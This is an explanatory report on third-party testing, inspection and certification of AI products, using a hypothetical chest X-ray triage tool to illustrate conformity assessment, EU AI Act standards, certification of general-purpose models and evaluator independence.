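# Third-party evaluation of AI products: testing, inspection and certification as part of quality infrastructure

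## Quality infrastructure and the place of AI evaluation in it

Quality infrastructure is the set of public and private bodies, rules and practices that lets people rely on products they cannot check for themselves. It has five parts: metrology (the science of measurement), standardisation, conformity assessment (showing that something, such as a product, meets stated requirements), accreditation (formal recognition that a testing, inspection or certification body is competent and impartial) and market surveillance (checks by public authorities on goods already on sale). Third-party evaluation of an AI product is conformity assessment by a body independent of both the product's maker and its user. It depends on the other four parts much as the evaluation of other products does.

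The economic problem behind the system is that buyers cannot observe quality. Nobody in a shop can see whether a kettle's insulation will hold.

Industrial countries built the parts of quality infrastructure one at a time from the industrial revolution onwards, and the need for a coordinated system became clear only as international trade grew. *The Evolution of Quality Infrastructure*, a background paper for the World Bank by Harmes-Liedtke, Ramkissoon and colleagues, traces the idea of a single system to development aid. Agencies that helped poorer countries set up laboratories and standards bodies called the package MSTQ or SQAM. People found these abbreviations hard to understand, and experts later replaced them with "quality infrastructure". Lists of the parts still differ. Harmes-Liedtke and colleagues count four technical parts and leave out market surveillance, while the OECD's *Reinforcing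 Regulatory Frameworks through Standards, Measurements and Assurance* includes it. The longer list suits software better, because software often keeps changing after it is sold.

### A kettle, from design to shop

The kettle's designers start from a standard, a document that records what a committee has agreed a safe kettle must do and how to check it. Suppose the standard limits leakage current, the small current that escapes through imperfect insulation to parts a person can touch, to 0.75 milliamperes. The designers work to that limit, and the laboratory tests the kettle against it. Most standards are voluntary, but a regulation can make them compulsory. In the EU, harmonised standards are voluntary, but following one brings a legal advantage.

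A limit of 0.75 milliamperes means little unless the factory's meter and the laboratory's meter would show the same value for the same current. Metrology supplies that agreement. The laboratory has its meter calibrated against a better instrument, whose own calibration traces back through a documented chain to a national metrology institute. Agreement in measurement is so basic that it was the subject of the first standard published by ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, in 1951. The standard set 20 degrees Celsius as the reference temperature for industrial length measurements. A one-metre steel bar grows by about a hundredth of a millimetre with each degree of warming, so two workshops at different temperatures can both measure correctly and still disagree about whether a part fits.

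Conformity assessment can begin once there is a requirement and a trustworthy meter. The manufacturer measures a prototype on its own bench and may then send some kettles to an outside laboratory. A certification body reviews the laboratory's report, may visit the factory, and issues a certificate. The kettles reach the shop with a mark on the base.

The shopkeeper can judge the quality of a laboratory no more easily than the buyer can judge the quality of a kettle. *Conformity assessment and accreditation policy in the UK* explains that the market needs assurance that the assessing bodies themselves work to acceptable standards. An accreditation body provides this assurance by sending its own assessors to the laboratory.

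Market surveillance comes after the other parts of quality infrastructure, once products are on sale. Officials take kettles from the shelves, test them and order a recall if they find a dangerous one. The OECD also describes a feedback loop in which governments use trends in compliance to revise regulations and standards. If many kettles fail at the same switch, for example, the standards committee needs to rewrite the clause that covers it.

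The line from design to shop simplifies how quality infrastructure works. Laboratories and accreditation bodies must themselves follow standards, and assessors examine a laboratory's measurements, among other things. Harmes-Liedtke and colleagues warn that the effect of any single part is hard to separate from the effects of the others.

### An AI product in the kettle's place

A hypothetical example is hospital software that flags chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung, which occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Some cases resolve by themselves, but others kill quickly, and an X-ray can wait hours for a radiologist. The software scores each new image between 0 and 1 for signs of collapse. If the score passes the manufacturer's threshold, the software moves the image to the top of the radiologist's queue. The software makes no diagnosis, and the radiologist still reads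 every X-ray.

Software that flags collapsed lungs on X-rays can miss one, leaving the patient waiting in the ordinary queue, or raise a false alarm, which moves another patient's urgent X-ray down the queue. Suppose the manufacturer promises that the software flags at least 90 percent of collapsed lungs and raises a false alarm on at most 10 percent of X-rays without one. A hospital manager cannot tell from a brochure whether that promise is true, just as a shopper cannot tell by looking at a kettle whether it is safe.

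ISO/IEC 17000, published by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC, 2020), defines the terms used for the ways of checking the promise. Conformity assessment is the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A specified requirement is any need or expectation stated in a law, a standard or elsewhere, and it can be detailed or general. The object of assessment is whatever the requirement applies to. Examples include products, processes, data, claims, persons and organisations. The X-ray software can illustrate the other main terms.

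| Term | Meaning | With the X-ray software |
|---|---|---|
| First-party activity | The provider of the object, or the person or organisation that is the object, does the assessing | The manufacturer tries the software on X-rays from a partner hospital |
| Second-party activity | Someone with a user's interest does the assessing | A hospital tries it on last year's X-rays before buying |
| Third-party activity | A body independent of the provider, and without a user's interest, does the assessing | An outside laboratory with no stake in the product runs the trial |
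| Testing | Determining one or more characteristics by a set procedure | Measuring what share of collapsed lungs the software flags |
| Inspection | Examining the object and judging it against detailed requirements or, by professional judgement, against general ones | An expert judges whether the on-screen warnings are clear enough for a doctor on a night shift |
| Audit | Gathering relevant information and evaluating it objectively to see how far requirements are met | Auditors trace how the manufacturer approves changes to the model |
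| Declaration | A first party's statement that the object meets the requirements | The manufacturer signs for its own product |
| Certification | A third party's statement to that effect, about anything except an assessing body's competence | A certification body issues a certificate for version 3.2 |
| Accreditation | A third party's statement that an assessing body is competent, impartial and consistent in specific activities | An accreditation body recognises the laboratory for tests of image-reading software |

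Some of these definitions differ from ordinary usage. "First", "second" and "third" describe an activity in relation to a given object, so a hospital acts as a second party when it tests a supplier's software and as a first party when it tests software that its own staff wrote. An outside consultant whom the manufacturer hires and controls is doing first-party work. ISO/IEC 17000 lists regulators among the second parties because they represent the users' interest. Declaration and certification have no second-party counterpart, so the vocabulary has no term for what a hospital does when it satisfies itself about a supplier's software and announces the result.

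An assessment that ends in failure is still a conformity assessment, and a statement of conformity gives no legal guarantee by itself. The standard defines neither "conformity" nor "compliance", so what an assessment can show depends entirely on the stated requirements. For example, if the requirements do not include that the software must work on X-rays of children, a conformity assessment will not show that it does.

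### The sequence of steps

Since 2001, ISO's committee on conformity assessment, CASCO, has described every assessment as a series of functions: selection, determination, and review, decision and attestation, followed by surveillance where needed. The fullest explanation is in a draft of ISO/IEC 17067, a companion standard on assessment schemes (ISO/IEC, 2025). A scheme is the set of rules that describes the objects of assessment, identifies the requirements and provides the method. Every assessment follows a scheme, which according to the draft may exist only by word of mouth.

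Selection covers planning and gathering material. For the kettle, this means choosing a standard and taking a sample from the production line, since kettles differ slightly from one another. For the software, the assessors first specify exactly what they are assessing: version 3.2, with this threshold, for adult patients, on images from these types of machine. Copies of the program are identical, but the X-rays it will process vary, so the assessors must sample X-rays. These must come from enough hospitals and enough kinds of patient to represent the places where the software will run. The assessors must also use a more reliable method to find out which of the X-rays really show a collapsed lung.

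Determination is what most people mean by evaluation. The laboratory runs the software on, say, 1,000 X-rays, of which 200 show a collapsed lung. The software flags 186 of the 200, or 93 percent, and raises false alarms on 56 of the other 800, or 7 percent. Other people may inspect the instructions for use and audit the manufacturer's procedures. The laboratory's report can state that the software passed if the scheme includes a rule for doing so. According to the draft of ISO/IEC 17067, however, such a pass applies only to the items tested, which here means those 1,000 X-rays.

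Review, decision and attestation extend the result from the sample to the product. A reviewer checks whether the evidence is suitable and adequate, for example whether the laboratory ran version 3.2, whether the sample included the portable machines that many wards use, and whether the requirements are those that the scheme names. Someone, who may also be the reviewer, then decides whether the whole body of evidence demonstrates that the requirements are fulfilled. The draft calls this decision "the defining activity of conformity assessment". Attestation, the last step, is the issue of a certificate or other statement, which can cover the entire object and not only the samples.

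Much of what AI developers call evaluation stops before anyone decides whether the results are good enough for a stated purpose. An outside group runs a model through a set of tasks and publishes the scores. This is still legitimate conformity assessment, since the draft allows schemes that contain only testing or inspection. But a hospital manager who has only a test report must review the results and make that decision alone.

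Surveillance, in this vocabulary, means repeating assessment activities systematically so that the statement stays valid. (Market surveillance is a separate activity that public authorities carry out whether or not anyone has issued a certificate.) Under the draft, surveillance is needed when the object can change significantly over time. A certified kettle design changes little, but the manufacturer of the X-ray software may release version 3.3 within weeks, and a hospital may replace its X-ray machines while the software stays the same. The scheme therefore needs rules for how much can change before a new assessment is due and how often to repeat the test. The draft allows both continuous surveillance through automated monitoring and checks at intervals.

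### Evaluating AI, and evaluating with AI

"AI in conformity assessment" can mean AI as the evaluator's tool or AI as the object being evaluated. Inspectors have long used X-rays to look for cracks in welds, and some now have AI software read the images. The object of evaluation is still the weld, so whether inspectors may rely on the software is a question about the inspection body. The chest X-ray software may be technically similar, but it is itself the object of evaluation, so whether hospitals may rely on it is a question about a product.

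Much of what quality-infrastructure bodies have published about AI concerns its use as a tool by evaluators. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) issued a first bulletin on this use in June 2025 and a second, jointly with its German counterpart DAkkS, in 2026. UKAS's *Understanding AI in accredited conformity assessment* (2026) introduces both bulletins and stresses that neither adds any requirement for accreditation. It also reminds conformity assessment bodies to notify their accreditation body when they adopt AI, and to explain the system's purpose, where they use it in the assessment process and how much they rely on it.

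Rules for using AI in conformity assessment can be confused with rules for assessing AI products. Anastasopoulos (2026) argues in *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Conformity Assessment* that AI is "neither uncharted nor ungoverned" within CASCO's standards, citing three drafts. The draft on certifying persons permits AI to invigilate examinations if the certification body controls for bias and maintains human oversight. The draft on inspection bodies treats AI as equipment that the body must validate before use. The draft on schemes holds whoever designs, deploys or operates an automated assessment tool responsible for its assessments. These provisions are fair evidence that evaluators remain accountable for the software they use, but they set no requirements or tests for the manufacturer of the chest X-ray software.

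Standards that treat AI as the object of assessment are at an earlier stage. *International Standards on AI*, an October 2026 overview by OIML, the international organisation for legal metrology, lists a published standard for bodies that certify AI management systems. These systems are the way an organisation runs its AI work. The nearest equivalent for AI systems themselves is ISO/IEC 42007, a framework for designing conformity assessment schemes. It was still a draft, open for comment until 3 November 2026.

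### How quality infrastructure came to claim AI

On 27 March 2024, the Lord Mayor of London, Michael Mainelli, hosted a summit at Mansion House with the TIC Council, the trade association of testing, inspection and certification companies. According to *Mansion House AI Summit* (2024), an account on Mainelli's website, the summit aimed to codify principles for the "adoption, deployment and market assurance" of AI. The phrase covers AI both as a tool that evaluators use and as a product that they evaluate.

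The summit endorsed a plan for a Walbrook AI Accord. In the statement of intent, *Walbrook AI QI Accord* (2024), the participants declare that quality infrastructure can deliver a rigorous assurance system, "ensuring that AI is safe, compliant, and aligned with societal values". The April text sent to INetQI, the international network of quality-infrastructure organisations, makes the more careful claim that the system helps enterprises to demonstrate these things (INetQI, *Walbrook AI QI Accord*, 2024). That is closer to what conformity assessment can do, though somebody would first have to state what alignment with societal values requires of a product. Neither text offers evidence for its claim. Both set out commitments, and the first of the April text's three aims is to advocate the use of quality infrastructure for AI.

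Accounts differ on who signed the Accord. Slides that ILAC (2024), the international body for laboratory accreditation, made available beforehand list UKAS and the TIC Council as due to sign on 14 May, at the TIC Council's summit in Brussels. NATA's *Global initiative launched on ethical challenges of AI* (2024), published in Australia two days after the summit, reports signatures from representatives of quality-infrastructure organisations in more than 25 nations. UKAS's *TIC Summit 2024* (2024) mentions no signing and describes the Accord as a voluntary and non-binding invitation to collaborate, so the discrepancy matters little.

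The Accord's practical result was the Artificial Intelligence Quality Infrastructure (AIQI) Consortium, a standing group set up by the TIC Council and UKAS, with organisations from over 25 countries. It follows AI legislation, promotes the use of quality infrastructure to policymakers and plans to develop an assurance framework and AI certification. The International Accreditation Forum, which coordinated the accreditation of certification bodies, joined in June 2025 (IAF, 2025) and merged with ILAC into a single organisation on 1 January 2026. The Consortium works on both the evaluation of AI and evaluators' use of AI. Its chair, Adam Leon Smith, lists skills for people who assess AI alongside the use of AI in conformity assessment, and UKAS thanked the Consortium for help with its 2025 bulletin on evaluators' tools. The TIC Council's hundred or so members sell evaluations and would gain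 from any rule that required more evaluations.

TIC Council's *Quality Infrastructure Framework for the Digitalised World* (2026), a strategy paper from February, sets out the industry's present position. Nearly all of it concerns tools for conformity assessment, such as drones that take samples, simulations that complement physical tests, and AI that looks for defects in radiographs. The paper rules out full automation of conformity decisions for now, and keeps responsibility with the assessing organisation whatever software it uses. TIC Council also asks regulators for independent evaluation of the AI that supports evaluators' decisions, with reference datasets, challenge tests and comparisons between systems. The software an inspector uses to read weld radiographs would then itself be assessed, and would need much the same kind of evidence as software that reads chest X-rays.

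## What is evaluated, and against which requirements

Every conformity assessment checks an object against a requirement, and even a careful measurement is of little use if the assessor has chosen the wrong object or the wrong requirement. The object is harder to identify for an AI product than for a physical product such as a kettle, because people use one AI product name for several different things.

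### Five objects under one name

An assessor can evaluate the X-ray software as a model, a system or a product. The model is the trained network that scores each image. The system is the model plus whatever else it needs to do its job, such as the code that fetches images from the hospital's archive, the threshold, the rule that reorders the queue and the radiologist's screen. The product is the system as the manufacturer sells it, in a numbered version with instructions and a stated purpose. An assessor can also evaluate the manufacturer as an organisation, by examining how its staff work, or a single claim, such as the promise to flag at least 90 percent of collapsed lungs.

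Suppose the laboratory measured its 93 percent detection rate by feeding the X-rays straight into the model. At the hospital, one X-ray in ten comes from a portable machine that leaves a label out of the image file, and the product's fetching code skips any file without that label. Of 200 X-rays that show a collapsed lung, 20 never reach the model. The model flags 93 percent of the other 180, or about 167. The laboratory's figure is therefore correct for the model, but the product as a whole detects only 84 percent of the collapsed lungs, which is less than promised.

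Other findings also can't be assumed to hold beyond what was evaluated. A system that works well on adults is still a poor product if its instructions let a children's hospital believe it will work there too. An audit showing that the manufacturer reviews every change carefully gives some reason to trust version 3.3, but careful manufacturers sometimes release bad versions. And even if the 90 percent claim is true at a hospital, moving an X-ray to the top of the queue at night doesn't help if no radiologist is on duty to read it.

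Researchers make the same mistake in published audits. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) cite an audit of melanoma-detection systems that measured only properties of the models, such as sensitivity (the share of real cases that a model finds). They also cite a count by Rismani and colleagues in which more than 57 percent of measures for responsible AI applied to the model and only 3 percent to the full system.

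### What auditors of AI systems have examined

Davis and colleagues reviewed the literature on audits that go beyond the model. They gathered 4,259 documents, nearly all from six academic databases they searched in November 2024, and kept 58. To qualify, a document had to treat system integration as central, meaning the way an AI system's parts work with each other, with the people and places around them, and with other AI systems.

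The review borrows three conditions for audits from the aerospace industry. The auditors should be external and independent. Their process should be systematic and traceable, and follow a standard or certification framework. The evidence should come from the same level as the requirement, so a requirement on the whole system calls for a test of the whole system. A laboratory that met this third condition would have run the X-ray software on files from the hospital's portable machines and found the missing labels.

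Davis and colleagues selected the 58 documents for meeting the condition about levels, so the fact that they meet it is not evidence about AI auditing in general. The documents do badly on independence and standards. Only 26 of them (44.8 percent) use the word "auditor", and most of those don't give the auditor's position or qualifications. Nearly three quarters describe an internal approach, often because only the developer's staff can access the data and the model. Fewer than 5 percent, meaning two documents at most, refer to an established standard or certification. The reviewers counted more than 28 auditing approaches aimed at 33 qualities, and about two thirds of the documents propose an approach without applying an existing one.

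These figures describe a somewhat old research literature. The reviewers excluded ISO and IEEE standards and acknowledge that academic databases under-represent industry work, so commercial certification hardly appears. Still, a hospital manager could not compare two audits from this literature, because the auditors probably looked for different things.

### What makes a requirement assessable

A requirement is assessable if it is specific enough for different assessors to reach the same verdict on the same object. "The software shall be accurate" is too vague, because two competent assessors could apply it to the same test results and disagree. "The software shall flag at least 90 percent of collapsed lungs" is more specific, but it still doesn't specify which patients to include, how large a collapse must be to count, or who decides whether a lung has collapsed.

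The European Commission has a checklist for standards, which it described in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and suit the legal requirement they serve. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it.

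Requirements also differ in what they specify. An outcome requirement, such as the 90 percent figure, specifies what the object must achieve and lets the maker decide how. A design requirement specifies how the maker must build the object, for example so that the screen shows the original X-ray beside the flag or the software logs every score. A process requirement specifies what people must do, such as having a second engineer approve each change to the threshold.

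Outcome requirements come closest to what a patient cares about, but checking them takes a lot of work, since somebody has to collect hundreds of X-rays and establish whether each one shows a collapsed lung. An inspector can check in an afternoon whether the software keeps a log, but software with an excellent log may still miss half the collapsed lungs. A committee can write process requirements without knowing what the product does, which helps when one standard has to cover both X-ray software and recruitment software, but a manufacturer can follow the process faithfully and still end up with a bad product.

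Accuracy shows how these kinds of requirement mix in practice. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) defines accuracy as an AI system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, and warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy. If statistical accuracy means the share of all answers that are right, and 10 of every 1,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung, then software that never flags a collapsed lung is 99 percent accurate. The Commission asked for standards that ensure "an appropriate level of accuracy" and make providers select, declare and reliably measure their own metrics and levels. It did not ask for a minimum figure for every system, and it asked for metrics for particular kinds of system only "where justified". Unless a standards committee goes further, the manufacturer of the X-ray software chooses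 its own level, such as 90 percent.

### The European standards for the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, states its requirements for high-risk AI systems in general terms. It leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, as EU product law has done since 1985. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing these standards in a joint committee, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021.

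The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. The request of June 2025 replaced the first one, covered the same ten areas and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, about ten weeks later. They missed that deadline too. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the missing standards were one reason legislators postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems. The amending law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

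The drafts themselves were part of the difficulty. In February 2025 the Commission had a dozen officials review all of them against its checklist, and they found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. In October 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the board allowed key drafts to skip the final formal vote if the public enquiry went well, and asked for small drafting groups of experts who were already active. When a draft skips the vote, comments from the enquiry have to wait for the next version of the standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

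The only harmonised standard completed so far is EN 18286, on quality management systems for organisations that provide AI systems. It came out in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Some accounts date it to October because the Commission's decision citing it appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The Parliament's briefing lists the rest as still in development. The table lists the main documents, with titles taken from *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, and pairs each with a question about the X-ray software that it might help to answer.

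| Subject | Document | State in October 2026 | Question about the X-ray software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published and cited | Who approves a new version? |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development | What happens to patients whom the software misses? |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | In development | Can the hospital reconstruct why an X-ray stayed in the ordinary queue? |
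| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development | Do the instructions name the patients for whom it works? |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development | Can the radiologist overrule the queue? |
| Evaluating computer vision | prEN 18281 | In development | How should a laboratory measure the share of collapsed lungs it flags? |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development | Could an intruder change the threshold? |
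| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development | Does it miss more collapsed lungs in women than in men? |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | In development | Do the training X-rays resemble those of the hospital? |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development | How should an assessor put the evidence together? |

The finished standard covers the organisation, so a manufacturer can follow a harmonised standard for quality management before it has one for measuring whether its software finds collapsed lungs. A standard for the organisation also fits poorly with the checklist, in which requirements on the product are preferable to requirements on the company. However, the AI Act leaves little choice here, because Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system.

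### What presumption of conformity gives a manufacturer

When a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who must disprove conformity. A manufacturer that takes another route must itself show that its methods satisfy the law.

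The advantage has limits. Adam Leon Smith chairs the AIQI Consortium and is also project leader for the quality-management standard, according to the consortium's *Consortium Chair and Vice-Chair*. In *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, Smith writes that a harmonised standard gives the presumption only once it has been cited, a point he calls widely misunderstood. A company that adopted EN 18286 in August 2026 could use it as guidance but did not have the presumption until 14 October.

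The presumption also covers only the requirements that the standard addresses. Each harmonised standard must carry an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act and lists relevant requirements that it does not cover. Following EN 18286 supports a presumption about the manufacturer's quality management, but not about the accuracy of the X-ray software. Even after a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object that it falls short of the law, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

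International standards are not automatically accepted for use under the EU AI Act. The European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, for this purpose because its concept of risk and overall objective differ from the Act's.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Lowering the threshold of the X-ray software catches more collapsed lungs but also moves more healthy people ahead of other patients in the queue. A statistician can calculate this trade-off, but deciding how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed collapse is a value judgment. Somebody has to make that judgment before a test can determine whether the risk is acceptable.

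Critics say that standards committees have no mandate to answer such questions. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying, argues that the technology industry dominates the committees and that companies write the rules for their own products in private, including rules meant to prevent violations of fundamental rights. The group complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. Its case is stronger because the EU's Court of Justice treats a cited standard as part of EU law.

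The Commission replied that the work needs technical expertise, and that companies, as the main users of the standards, can reasonably take an active part. It added that, according to a questionnaire launched in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It also said that representatives of small firms lead the working group on risk and quality management, and that it reviews standards itself before they are cited. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* offers some support on consumer participation, as it credits the consumer organisation ANEC with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning.

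The questionnaire is weak evidence. The Commission concedes it has no official statistics on this, and the list of members available to it does not give their employers, so outsiders cannot check the proportions. Headcounts also leave out how much time each expert can spend, and the small groups of already active experts formed in 2025 favour those who have the most time.

In April 2026 the European Ombudsman wrote to the Commission that important transparency issues remained, and noted that the Court had ordered disclosure of finished standards without deciding about minutes and participant lists (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and judged the Commission's review of the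 standards meaningful, but suggested ways to make the procedure more open. Her decision answers the charge that nobody supervises the committees but not the complaint about mandate, because the Commission maintains that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content so long as the standard fits the law, and the law requires only an "appropriate" level.

A standards committee can also leave providers to decide how much risk is acceptable. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* describes a draft standard that covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to *AI Risk Management*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify an acceptable level itself. The public could comment on the draft in Germany until 11 November 2026 (DIN, 2026). If the final standard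 keeps this approach, the committee will avoid imposing its own values, but the choice will pass to providers, which have even less of a public mandate. An assessor will be able to confirm that a provider has criteria and applies them, but a hospital buying the product will still have to ask what those criteria are.

### A model without a single purpose

So far the object has had a purpose. The X-ray software exists to move some patients up a queue, and every sensible requirement follows from that. Large language models such as those behind chatbots have no such purpose. The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different systems further down the supply chain. There is a tempting argument that nobody can certify such a model as safe:

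1. To certify something as safe is to state, on evidence, that it fulfils specified safety requirements.
2. A safety requirement limits the risk of harm, and that risk depends on what people use the object for.
3. A general-purpose model has no single intended use. Developers may build it into a tutor, a legal search tool or a triage system, and into things nobody has thought of yet.
4. Nobody can therefore write requirements that cover every use, or choose a set of tests that represents them all.
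5. So nobody can certify the model as safe.

The Commission's request for standards on high-risk systems defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and asks for protection against risks "in view of their intended purpose". The intended purpose also affects whether assessors can test a representative sample of uses. Assessors of X-ray software cannot test every future X-ray, but they can describe the population of X-rays the software will process and draw a fair sample from it. They cannot do this for everything people might ask of a language model next year, through products that do not exist yet, because there is no population to sample from.

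That a general-purpose model cannot be certified for every use does not mean it cannot be certified at all. Steel bolts have no single purpose either, and manufacturers certify them for strength without promising that every bridge will stand. Some dangers of a language model also depend little on the purpose of the product that uses it. A model that gives workable instructions for making a poison is dangerous in both a tutor and a legal search tool, and a committee could write a requirement about that. The AI Act allows for this approach in principle, since it provides for harmonised standards, with a presumption of conformity, for general-purpose models as well as for high-risk systems. The argument against certification supports only the narrower claim that "safe" is not an assessable requirement unless a use or a danger is named.

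One way forward is to assess the model for a stated use. Suppose a company builds a general-purpose model into a system that reads chest X-rays and flags collapsed lungs. The laboratory can then assess that system for a familiar purpose, with the same test it would run on any rival product. The result will not carry over to the same model in a tutor, so each use needs its own assessment. The system also depends on a supplier the company does not control. Davis and colleagues describe an Argentine financial start-up, Belo, that lost access to Anthropic's model Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. A supplier could also update its model without notice, which would leave the company with test results for a model it no longer runs. In the few audits in the review that dealt with general-purpose models, the model's provider and the company using it rarely worked together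 to trace problems from one to the other.

Evaluators can also assess a claim made by the developer. This is already common for company statements about greenhouse gas emissions, and ISO/IEC 17029, an international standard published in 2019, sets requirements for the bodies that do this work. The standard distinguishes verification, which confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use or outcome is plausible. If a developer states that its model refused 98 percent of 5,000 dangerous requests before release, a verifier can examine the requests, the answers and the scoring. If the developer states that misuse will stay rare next year, a validator can only examine whether the assumptions and reasoning behind the claim are sound.

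When an evaluation verifies a developer's claims, the developer chooses what to claim. A reported 98 percent success rate on 5,000 requests may be accurate, but the requests may have been easy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors verify the safety and security claims of the leading AI developers. To address this problem, it recommends giving auditors deep access to non-public information and the freedom to define their own metrics, instead of having them merely confirm the company's chosen approach. An auditor who works this way begins to test the model as well as the claim, and needs a requirement that comes from somewhere other than the claim.

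Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to judge developers against their own safety policies, which makes the organisation the object of assessment. A company policy can serve as a specified requirement. If a company commits in its policy not to sell a model until a named team has tested it for help with cyberattacks, an auditor can establish whether the team did so. But the developer wrote the policy, and a vague policy is easy to follow. The audit finding also concerns the company's conduct, and the model may still be dangerous. Inferring that the model is safe because the company followed its policy would be an example of what Brundage and colleagues call "abstraction errors", in which someone treats one part of the picture as enough to judge the whole. They have in mind the reverse case, in which someone tests a model and draws conclusions about the company.

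They therefore add regulations and industry best practices to the criteria an auditor should use, which would keep developers from choosing all the criteria they are judged against. In the EU, such external criteria are still limited. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to a voluntary Code of Practice, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

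## What makes an evaluator independent

Even good criteria are of little use if the evaluator has a reason to find that the developer meets them. ISO/IEC 17000 defines independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome of an assessment, which can mean freedom from bias or from conflicts of interest. The ISO/IEC standards for laboratories and certification bodies are slightly less strict, since they allow a conflict of interest if the evaluator resolves it so that it does not affect the work. A stricter rule would hardly be practical, because somebody has to pay the evaluator.

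A hospital manager wants an evaluator to be impartial. Independence is mostly a proxy for impartiality, because people can find out who owns a laboratory but cannot see whether an assessor hoped the product would pass.

### Ways of depending on a developer

An evaluator's independence depends on five separate things: who owns it, who pays it, who works for it, who chooses the test method and whether it can publish the results. A problem with any one of them can make an evaluation misleading. The manufacturer of the X-ray software might own part of the laboratory that tests it, or be the laboratory's biggest customer. The engineer who runs the test might have worked for the manufacturer last year. The manufacturer might choose the X-rays used in the test, or the contract might let it keep a bad report secret.

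An evaluator needs the right to publish its results, even when every laboratory is honest. Suppose the software flags 88 percent of collapsed lungs, and the manufacturer promised 90. A laboratory that tests it on 200 collapsed lungs will still measure 90 percent or more about 23 percent of the time, by chance. If the manufacturer commissions five such tests from five laboratories, each with its own X-rays, the chance that at least one report shows a pass is about 72 percent. If the laboratories have no right to publish, the manufacturer can release that report and withhold the others.

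According to Brundage and colleagues, outside assessments of leading AI developers that rely on non-public information run mostly under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and the developers can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluator publishes. Sometimes the public does not even learn who the evaluator was. An evaluator may also depend too heavily on one developer's fees. In financial auditing, a client that supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees is a common warning sign. Brundage and colleagues suspect that evaluators of the leading AI developers would need a higher limit because there are so few of those developers to work for.

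### Four hard cases

A consultancy that helps a manufacturer choose the threshold for its X-ray software and tests the product a year later is checking its own work, even if it owns no shares in the manufacturer. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) bars pollution auditors from auditing a plant if their earlier services mean they would be checking themselves. Having different staff do the test helps only partly, because the consultancy still stands to lose its advisory fees. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an article based on interviews with people in the trade, reports that many AI evaluators have commercial relationships with companies whose systems they might evaluate. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that being a purely independent evaluator is "nearly impossible" at present.

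Under ISO/IEC 17000, an AI developer that tests a rival's model is a third party, because it neither provides the model nor has a user's interest in it. But it gains if the model does badly, so it is independent without being impartial. A good result from a rival is therefore unusually believable, but someone else needs to repeat the test if the result is bad. This reasoning does not apply when two developers test each other's models, since each then has a reason to go easy on the other and hope for the same in return.

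A non-profit evaluator that is funded by donations and charges developers nothing still depends on them for access to their next models. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers take part in these evaluations voluntarily, so evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that would lose them future access. This pressure can exist without any threat from the developer. Dependence on access is also harder to see than dependence on fees, because a reader can compare a fee with the evaluator's total income, but access does not appear in any accounts.

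A state institute has no shareholders or clients, but political interests can weaken its independence. The government that funds it may want the national AI industry to grow, or may be planning to buy the model. In the second case, the institute acts for a user, which makes it a second party. Public reporting on government-led assessments is also uncommon and limited, according to Brundage and colleagues, who single out the UK's AI Security Institute for publishing more than others.

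None of the four is disqualified from all evaluations. The consultancy could test a product it never advised on, and the non-profit could test a model that anyone can download.

### The argument for using outsiders

The usual argument for third-party evaluation rests on three claims: that developers have a conflict of interest when they judge their own products, that outsiders can detect the faults that matter, and that outsiders' findings change what developers do. All three are necessary, because an impartial evaluator is no help if it can't find the faults or if everyone ignores its findings.

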